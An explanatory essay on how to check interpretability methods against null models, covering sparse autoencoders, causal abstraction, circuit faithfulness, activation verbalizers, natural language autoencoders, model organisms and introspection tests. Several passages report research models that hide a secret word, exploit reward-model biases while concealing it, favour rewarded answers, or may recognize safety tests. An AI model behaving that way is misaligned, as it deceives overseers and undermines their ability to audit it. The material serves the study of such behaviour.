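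One measure did separate the two kinds of network. It was the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread more widely. In trained networks the entropy rose with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In randomized networks it stayed lower, because latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. High entropy does not prove abstraction, however, since the control had high entropy at every layer.

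### How well random directions can reconstruct an activation

Another check is to keep the trained network and randomize part of the explanation. A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which latents are active and how strongly, and its decoder gives each latent a direction. The autoencoder reconstructs the network's activation by multiplying each active latent's direction by that latent's strength and adding the results. The explained variance is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always giving the network's average activation.

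A rough calculation shows how well this can work without any learned directions. Take a large set of random directions and an activation x, measured from the average activation. Keep the k directions with the largest dot products with x, and add them up in proportion to those dot products. The chosen directions all point slightly towards x, so their components along x add up, while the rest largely cancels. If A is the sum of the k squared cosines between x and the chosen directions, the sum, suitably scaled, explains a share of about

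A/(1 + A)

of the squared length of x. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best 20 have an average cosine of about 0.28 with x, so A is about 1.6 and the share is about 60%. This holds for any x, including pure noise.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 active features. They then trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match how the data was made. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction closely matched it.

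When all features were equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance, not far above the 60% that random directions can reach. These three recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

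In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly those that appeared most often.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it strictly limits how many latents are active for each activation, which leaves less room for other solutions. The other designs apply looser limits. The experiment is therefore evidence against using explained variance to judge recovery, but not against every autoencoder. It also relied on the assumption that features occur independently, which is false for real text.

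### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, called soft-frozen, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, only the decoder and the encoder's activation thresholds were trained, and the rest of the encoder stayed random.

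The main results suggest that the usual measures barely distinguish a restricted autoencoder from a fully trained one. The best restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. On sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent can identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, the restricted version scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.72.

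These figures come from different restricted versions, however. The results for the BatchTopK design, with about 160 active latents per token, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

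The frozen decoder in the table had random directions with the same covariance as the real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the explained variance was 0.43. The calculation above predicts 0.41 for the best 160 of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, so most of that score can be reached without learning.

A partly frozen autoencoder is a useful null model for a score only if the score depends on the frozen part. Sparse probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The version with a frozen decoder still had a trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 may reflect what the encoder learned. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test for these measures. The version with a frozen encoder scored 0.64 on probing, where chance is 0.5, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7,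 while the fully trained autoencoder's latents averaged 0.90.

In the causal editing test, an edit should change one fact and leave others alone. For example, researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. Making no edit should score about 0.5, because it preserves the other facts but leaves the target unchanged. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 was only about a quarter of the fully trained autoencoder's.

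The strong editing result therefore comes from the soft-frozen version, whose directions could still change considerably during training. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. When they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the free component to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This suggests that small adjustments to the starting directions are enough for effective editing, though those adjustments are still learned.

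The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than a restricted version in all 30 comparisons, which covered two designs and three combinations of model and layer. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had three training runs. At a later layer of Gemma, all the editing scores were close to 0.5, even for the fully trained autoencoders, so similar scores there provide no evidence about learned features.

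Training does improve these scores, but often by less than a score of 0.90 or 0.72 alone would suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They also report that frozen versions of TopK stayed close to the fully trained one on real activations, and infer that TopK's success with artificial data doesn't carry over to real data. The comparison doesn't establish this, because nobody knows the true features of Gemma, and TopK may have recovered them without these measures showing it.

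### Causal abstraction with unlimited maps

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. One common test case uses sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task checks whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

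To test whether the network uses the algorithm, researchers look for the part of the network's activations that holds the algorithm's intermediate variable, here the position of the giver. They copy that part from the network's run on a sentence where the first person is the giver into its run on the sentence about Kristi. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

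The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers pass the activations through an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts them into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between sentences, apply φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network. They train φ to make the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm would give. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

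Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
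4. The network has room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds φ like a lookup table. Since there are countably many inputs, φ can give each activation a code in which every coordinate value is unique to that activation. Suppose two sentences have the codes (0.1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.6). The first coordinate alone identifies the sentence, so it determines the value of the algorithm's variable for that sentence.

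Swapping the first coordinate of the second sentence into the code of the first sentence gives (0.2, 0.5). No sentence has this code, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. The algorithm prescribes an output for this combination, say "Kristi". By the third assumption, some activation makes the rest of the network output "Kristi". In fact, uncountably many do, so an unused one is always available. The same construction works for every other combination, so every swap gives the right answer, however the network actually solves the task.

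The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they can't solve the task and so violate the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally, using a reversible neural network as φ. They trained it on a million swaps, for language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On randomly initialized models of every size, it reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, where guessing between the two names would give about 50%. It also worked well on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, although these never learned the task. On a separate task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, the accuracy on a small random network was over 80%.

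These accuracies come from sentences that were not in the training data. The map φ had learned a general way of choosing activations that made a random network produce the required name. Ordinary held-out data therefore can't reveal this fault, because they measure how well φ generalizes, not whether the network or φ computes the name.

On a harder split, where the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, Sutter and colleagues could no longer find a map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. This split therefore distinguished the two models, but researchers would have to know which kind of new input to test. A more flexible map, or one trained on more names, might also work for the random model on this split.

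The theorem also guarantees only that a map exists, and training may not find it. On the task with pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. The nonlinear map scored about 50% for this algorithm. When trained on 1,000 examples, the map could fit over 99% of them, so it had enough capacity to memorize a small set but not to represent the complicated function in the proof.

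Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test at least partly meaningful again. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task with names at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly before and after that point, whereas the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have performed part of the task too. A linear map can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive to trust the linear result here, but say they cannot justify that intuition formally.

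### Circuits chosen by the score that judges them

A circuit is a set of components in a network, with the connections between them, that researchers think produces some behaviour. To test a circuit, they replace the signals on all the other connections with signals from another prompt (resampling), average signals or zeros. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the output still matches that of the whole network.

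Many automated methods use faithfulness to find the circuit. A simple search tests each connection in turn and removes it if doing so hardly changes the faithfulness score. The remaining circuit will have a high score because the search kept the connections that the score depended on.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each of 20 prompts, and a candidate circuit has a 50% chance of matching each answer. About one such candidate in a million will match all 20. There are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to choose 24 connections from 1,000, so a thorough enough search could find many perfect matches. On 20 new prompts, each of these would match only 10 on average. Real circuits aren't independent guesses, but the example shows why researchers can't use the same prompts for the search and the final test.

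New prompts don't help if the score itself ranks the wrong circuit higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size on 100 prompts by faithfulness, measured as the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and the whole model's. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the model's actual answer. Across four automated search methods, the circuit with better faithfulness under resampling gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

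A score unrelated to the answers would be wrong about half the time, so faithfulness is informative. But a search makes many such comparisons, and errors at this rate could cause it to replace a better circuit with a worse one.

The errors also occurred when no search was involved. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of known circuits for others, keeping the circuits the same size. In one task, a model has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. Under resampling, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs, and the average loss in those pairs was only 1.2 percentage points. Under zero ablation, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

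Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replaced signals, which give the circuit's components inputs they would never receive in normal operation. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with those inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 persistent errors, but the researchers selected these cases, so 96% is not an estimate for errors in general.

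The measure of good answers also runs each circuit with resampled signals outside it, as does one of the scores it is used to judge. This overlap would favour resampling over zeros even if neither reflected how the whole model works. The two measures can also disagree for harmless reasons, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer while a large one can leave it the same.

### Random circuits as a null model

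An obvious null model for a circuit is a random set of the same number of connections, but it is very easy to beat. Suppose a behaviour depends on a chain of four connections and the circuit keeps 3% of the network's connections. A random set of that size includes the whole chain with probability 0.03⁴, or about 8 in 10 million. Nearly all random sets will therefore break the behaviour completely, and any circuit that contains a working chain will beat them. A circuit could beat thousands of random sets and still miss half of the mechanism or include many irrelevant connections.

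Beating random sets supports the modest claim that the choice of connections matters. To show that her circuit is better than other plausible ones, she needs to compare it with stronger alternatives. She could require the random sets to connect the input to the output, or replace a few components at a time as Geng and colleagues did.

She could also run the entire search on networks with random weights, following the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. This would show whether the search finds equally faithful circuits in networks that have learned nothing. It may well do so, since the paper cites exhaustive studies of toy models that found many incompatible explanations even for random networks. The test would only be informative if the random network's output varied between prompts, because almost any circuit could reproduce a nearly constant output.

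### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of these failures stem from a deeper problem it calls non-identifiability. To look for an explanation, researchers have to choose which questions about the network it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The explanation is identifiable if these choices leave a single best candidate, ignoring differences that don't matter, but often several meaningfully different candidates do equally well.

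The paper gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals X. Testing a circuit means setting the nodes outside it to 0. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't identify a single one, because the first two are the same size and A and B are exactly alike.

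If a researcher instead sets A to 1, the real network always outputs 1. The circuit with only B doesn't include A, so it predicts an output of X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Swapping signals between inputs can therefore distinguish explanations that replacing signals with zeros cannot. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

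A test can fail to identify a unique mechanism and still rule out some explanations. In the example, the original test rules out a circuit with neither node, which always outputs 0 and so fails whenever X is 1. Passing the test supports the conclusion that A or B is enough to produce the output, but not that A is the mechanism. With unlimited alignment maps, however, every algorithm for the task is guaranteed to fit, so a perfect score can't rule any of them out.

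Some researchers hope to recover the one algorithm that a network really implements. The paper argues that they need identifiability most, because their evidence has to rule out every other algorithm. Others judge explanations by their usefulness, so an explanation that isn't unique may be good enough for them. The paper presents this view sympathetically but argues that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

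Whether an explanation is useful also depends on what it is used for. The circuit with A alone always predicts the output of the two-node network correctly, but it would mislead someone who wanted to switch the behaviour off, because removing A changes nothing while B still copies the input.

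## Tests whose answer the experimenter supplied

Researchers often test an interpretability method on a case where they already know the answer, so they can tell whether the method got it right. Such a test is informative only if finding the answer requires the ability they want to measure. If they have made the answer obvious, a method without that ability will find it too.

### Descriptions that repeat the input

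An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and the verbalizer, asked which city this is, answers "Paris". The verbalizer may have decoded "Paris" from the target's activations, or it may have decoded only "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the city from what it learned in training, in which case the answer shows only what the target read.

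Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two kinds of verbalizer with a model that had no activations to read. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For the baseline, a model of the same type as the target simply received the original text and the question. The average accuracies over six kinds of question were:

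| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LIT did significantly better than the baseline on the two kinds of question about athletes and significantly worse on one about food. Overall, though, a good score on these questions doesn't require access to the target.

Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text and the question also averaged 0.64. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text to account for LIT's whole score, although this doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text.

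To test for knowledge that only the target had, the researchers invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version the facts matched the usual associations of the names, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts, so that a name was no longer a clue to the country, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers then agreed better with the original facts than with the ones the target had learned. In a third version, with fantasy names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on every question.

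A score of zero could also mean that the target hadn't computed the person's favourite food at the tokens and layers the verbalizer read. On a larger set of fantasy people, a linear probe recovered the attributes from the target's activations 18% to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The activations probably contained some of the information, though perhaps not much.

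The reverse experiment is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizers, but not the target, on the fantasy people. The verbalizers gave the "right" answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these must have been lucky guesses, especially for Patchscopes, which gets one attempt per layer. But none can have come from the target, which was never trained on these people.

### Activation oracles and text inversion

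In what researchers call text inversion, a verbalizer recovers the input text from the target model's activations and then answers from that text. This problem is hard to avoid because the target computes its activations from the text and its own weights. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target has the same weights, so once it has recovered the text, it could in principle work out anything the target did. One way to avoid this is to ask about something the target learned in further training after the copy was made.

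*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a verbalizer trained on about a million examples of many kinds of question so that it can answer new kinds. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another test is weaker evidence because the target model's prompt includes the secret instruction in base64, a simple encoding that an oracle might be able to decode if it recovered the prompt exactly.

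Karvonen and colleagues also made their own version of the test with shuffled biographies. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers, so the oracles were picking up information that wasn't in the text. They recovered only a small part of the information the targets could give, since the targets answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

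In most practical uses, researchers want to ask about a model's reasoning rather than a secret they planted. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to write questions of this kind that text inversion wouldn't help answer. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning in two and ask something about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Training on these questions instead of the older ones raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

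One AObench test takes activations from identical tokens preceded by different text and checks whether the oracle's answers about them differ. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will fail, but one that recovers the earlier text could pass, since that text is what makes the activations differ.

A more direct control is to train a model on the same task with the full text and no activations. Bauer and colleagues did this once, early in the project, and the text-only model performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They argue that if the result held on every task, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, but not for monitoring a model whose text we can already read.

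Some results suggest that the oracle has an advantage over a model that reads the text. In a task about why a model is about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation. With about 20 activations it matched a model that had the full text, and with 50 it beat that model, scoring 2.10. A comparison that used one activation would have missed this, so the choice of how many activations to show the oracle can also produce a false negative.

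### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to avoid the need for known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into a description, and a reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

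‖h − R(V(h))‖².

If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried a lot of information about it. The description can still be false. Let π be a rule that swaps descriptions one for one, for example by exchanging "Paris" and "Berlin" wherever they occur. Replace the verbalizer with V′(h) = π(V(h)), and let the new reconstructor undo the swap before it starts, so that R′(d) = R(π⁻¹(d)). Then

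R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Each activation's reconstruction is unchanged, but every true description that mentioned Paris now mentions Berlin. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to distinguish a truthful pair of models from one that shares a private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require the text to be related in meaning to the activation. For that, they rely on first training both models on ordinary summaries of text, and on a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from that starting point. They found little sign of a private code between the models, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly worsened the reconstruction.

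Errors of detail are a bigger problem in practice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can do this while being wrong about the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction favoured the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was the same description, fluently rewritten to make one, two or four of its claims false, reconstruction favoured the true one only 56% to 64% of the time.

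The size of the reconstruction error helps to explain this. Making a detail false by changing one token of the description turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, which makes little difference when the reconstruction of the original description already missed the true activation by 22 degrees.

A false claim can even help reconstruction. In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA's description offers three wrong names, with the surnames Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. These share letters with the right name, which a reconstructor could plausibly use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it. It describes cases where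 the reconstruction depends on a claim's wording although its content is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had hoped they could at least use reconstruction to check individual claims. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the pattern was too noisy to rely on for a particular description. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their NLAs trained and reconstruction improved.

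Lek and colleagues found that, in the three open models they retrained, reconstruction quality had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of confabulation (made-up claims). These correlations should be discounted somewhat, because the index also counts faults of writing and any two quantities that rise steadily over a training run will correlate strongly. The absolute rates are stronger evidence. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the activation, since a model may represent things that the text doesn't state, but this doesn't apply to claims about what the text says.

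The same descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Lek and colleagues could slow the growth in confabulation by rewarding descriptions that predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one, though they note that this reward may still favour unsupported wording.

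NLAs also need tests that don't depend on reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 privately recognizes safety tests. Nobody can observe this directly, so they changed conditions that should affect such a belief and counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned being tested. The count moved as predicted each time, but some of the changes give stronger evidence than others. In one, the researchers added a vector for "being tested" to every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the NLA can read that vector at all, its descriptions are almost certain to mention testing, just as the honesty score had to rise after the push. In another, they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. This also changed the text, so the count could have moved because the NLA was recovering the text rather than a belief.

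Their experiment on rewards is better evidence. A prompt asked Opus for an odd number but also contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers took the NLA's description at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the results to Opus's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't introduce a new number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word.

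### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so they can test whether a method discovers it. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training can leave traces of the trait almost everywhere in the model.

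They compared each organism's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the trait. Write the difference on text x as

δ(x) = c + e(x),

where c is the same for every text and e(x) varies around zero. Averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts leaves c almost unchanged and shrinks the rest by a factor of about 100. If fine-tuning has added any constant push, it will stand out.

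Researchers studied 33 model organisms, built from seven models by training them on false facts or training them to give bad advice, conceal a secret word or, in one case, express a preference for cats. In most of them, the average difference between the organism's activations and the original model's revealed what the organism had been trained on. When the researchers converted these differences into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of organism and the model. The tokens for an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes included "Culinary". Adding the difference to the organism's activations made it write text that resembled its training data.

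Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each organism had been trained for. When the agent could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the organisms, and when it could ask none, for 82%. An agent without the clues did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The method works, but the model organisms were easy cases for it. The researchers found few or no such traces after broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant. They suspect overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making text about baking more likely. To check, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of c with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions on ordinary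 text improved in two of them. The result for the third was ambiguous because fine-tuning had changed that model so much that replacing activations along almost any direction did some harm.

The remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the broad topic. But the model organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces also faded fastest.

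Karvonen and colleagues used this remedy and ran into the same problem. They trained six models on bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. They chose the bad advice because it can cause broader misalignment, but only one of the six models became misaligned outside the subject of its advice. Agents could score above 2 out of 5 only if they noticed something wrong with the model, which may have been impossible for most of these models. Unless researchers confirm that a trait survives dilution, they risk marking a method down for failing to find a trait the model doesn't have.

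The case for model organisms is that researchers know which hidden traits they planted, so they can count how many a method misses. They can't do this with an ordinary model, whose hidden traits are unknown. Organisms also let researchers compare methods on equal terms, and including unaltered models lets them count false alarms. Failing an easy test is also informative, since a method that can't find an obvious trait is unlikely to find a subtler one. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about organisms and want harder, more realistic ones.

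Even with a good organism, the verbalizer's answer may come from its own memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data. But the NLA started as a copy of the organism, so it had learned about the study too and might have mentioned it from memory. The source of the answer doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the cause, but it does matter for the claim that NLAs read activations. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which is some evidence that memory alone wasn't enough.

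### Naming an injected concept and noticing the injection

Researchers can also put the answer directly into a model's activations. Concept-injection tests do this to find out whether models can introspect, meaning report accurately on their own internal states. Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

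A model is almost certain to name the concept if the push is strong enough and continues while the model answers. Adding a vector for bread near the end of the network tends to raise the score for "bread" directly, like the push towards "Paris" in the logit-lens example. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls it unsurprising that a model can then produce the word. The paper measures naming separately by starting the model's answer for it, with words to the effect that it has detected a thought about something, and letting it finish the sentence.

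Noticing the injection is different, because the word "yes" has no obvious connection with bread. The model has to answer "yes" when there is an injection and "no" when there isn't. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one, so its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Choosing the best layer and strength will have inflated the 20% somewhat, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

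The false-positive rate is essential here. These are the rates of "yes" for two open models:

| Model and condition | With injection | Without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, brief prompt | 0.3% | 0.2% |
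| The same, with a document about introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The Gemma figures come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The untrained Gemma's detection rate is nearly four times the trained one's, but it outputs "yes" just as often when nothing has happened. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests does seem to uncover a real ability, since detections rise by 53 points and false positives by only 7.

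An injection might also make a model say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the rate of "yes" didn't rise. Or the vector might push the model toward talking about bread, and claiming to have noticed a thought gives it a way to do that. Lindsey therefore told the model that if it noticed nothing, it could talk about any concept. The model still detected 18% of injections.

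*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds a geometric argument. If a vector worked only by pushing the activations along a fixed "yes" direction, the opposite vector would push them towards "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between each pair's vectors, then the negative of that difference. Gemma detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

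The Qwen figures in the table are the average probabilities that the model gives to "yes", taken from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected the concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, and stopped injecting it before asking the question. So the model couldn't be responding to an ongoing injection or to anything odd in its own earlier words.

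Under these conditions naming was no longer guaranteed. When Qwen had to choose from nine concepts, readings from a late layer identified programming 99.9% of the time but never identified cats or bread. These results come from the best of 24 prompt combinations, so they overstate what a typical prompt would show.

The control questions gave mixed results. Injection changed the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. But for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, this increase was larger than the increase for the question about introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that these controls are inconclusive. The effect of the prompt also varies between models. The document about introspection that helped Qwen lowered the balanced accuracy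 of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested for a subtler bias, in which an injection makes "yes" more likely only in this particular set-up. It found more detection than its controls could explain, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. Its authors have since withdrawn their original reading of one control, which asked about a third person, because their analysis was incomplete. The evidence that some models can notice an injection is fairly good, but the measured rates depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

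### Agents that may remember the answer

AI agents can now do interpretability research, and an obvious way to test them is to see whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. These were mostly attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The agent ran experiments to work out what each component did, and Claude then grouped the components by function. A judge model, GPT-5, compared the explanations with those in the original papers.

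The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but a simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass, did about as well. The researchers then asked Claude to describe, without any experiments, the circuit for completing sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Claude listed heads by layer and number, with their functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For other tasks, Claude couldn't recite the published answer but could guess something similar, since there are a limited number of plausible ways to do a simple task.

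The memorization was easy to miss because Claude didn't mention that it recognized the task, usually avoided the original paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then fell substantially. It would not have fallen if Claude had been working purely from memory. The nearly steady accuracy below 70% is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been remembering the answer or finding the pattern despite the noise.

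The published answers can also be wrong, and then an agent loses marks for a correct answer. One paper had described an attention head as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues found that, in 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got most of that head's attention only 42% of the time.

They propose an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and used the change in the model's predictions as the distance between them. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette, a standard measure of how well separated groups are. For a head whose average distance is a to the others in its group and b to the nearest other group, it is

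(b − a)/max(a, b).

With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.2. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, which were higher than the random averages on every task but usually lower than the experts' scores.

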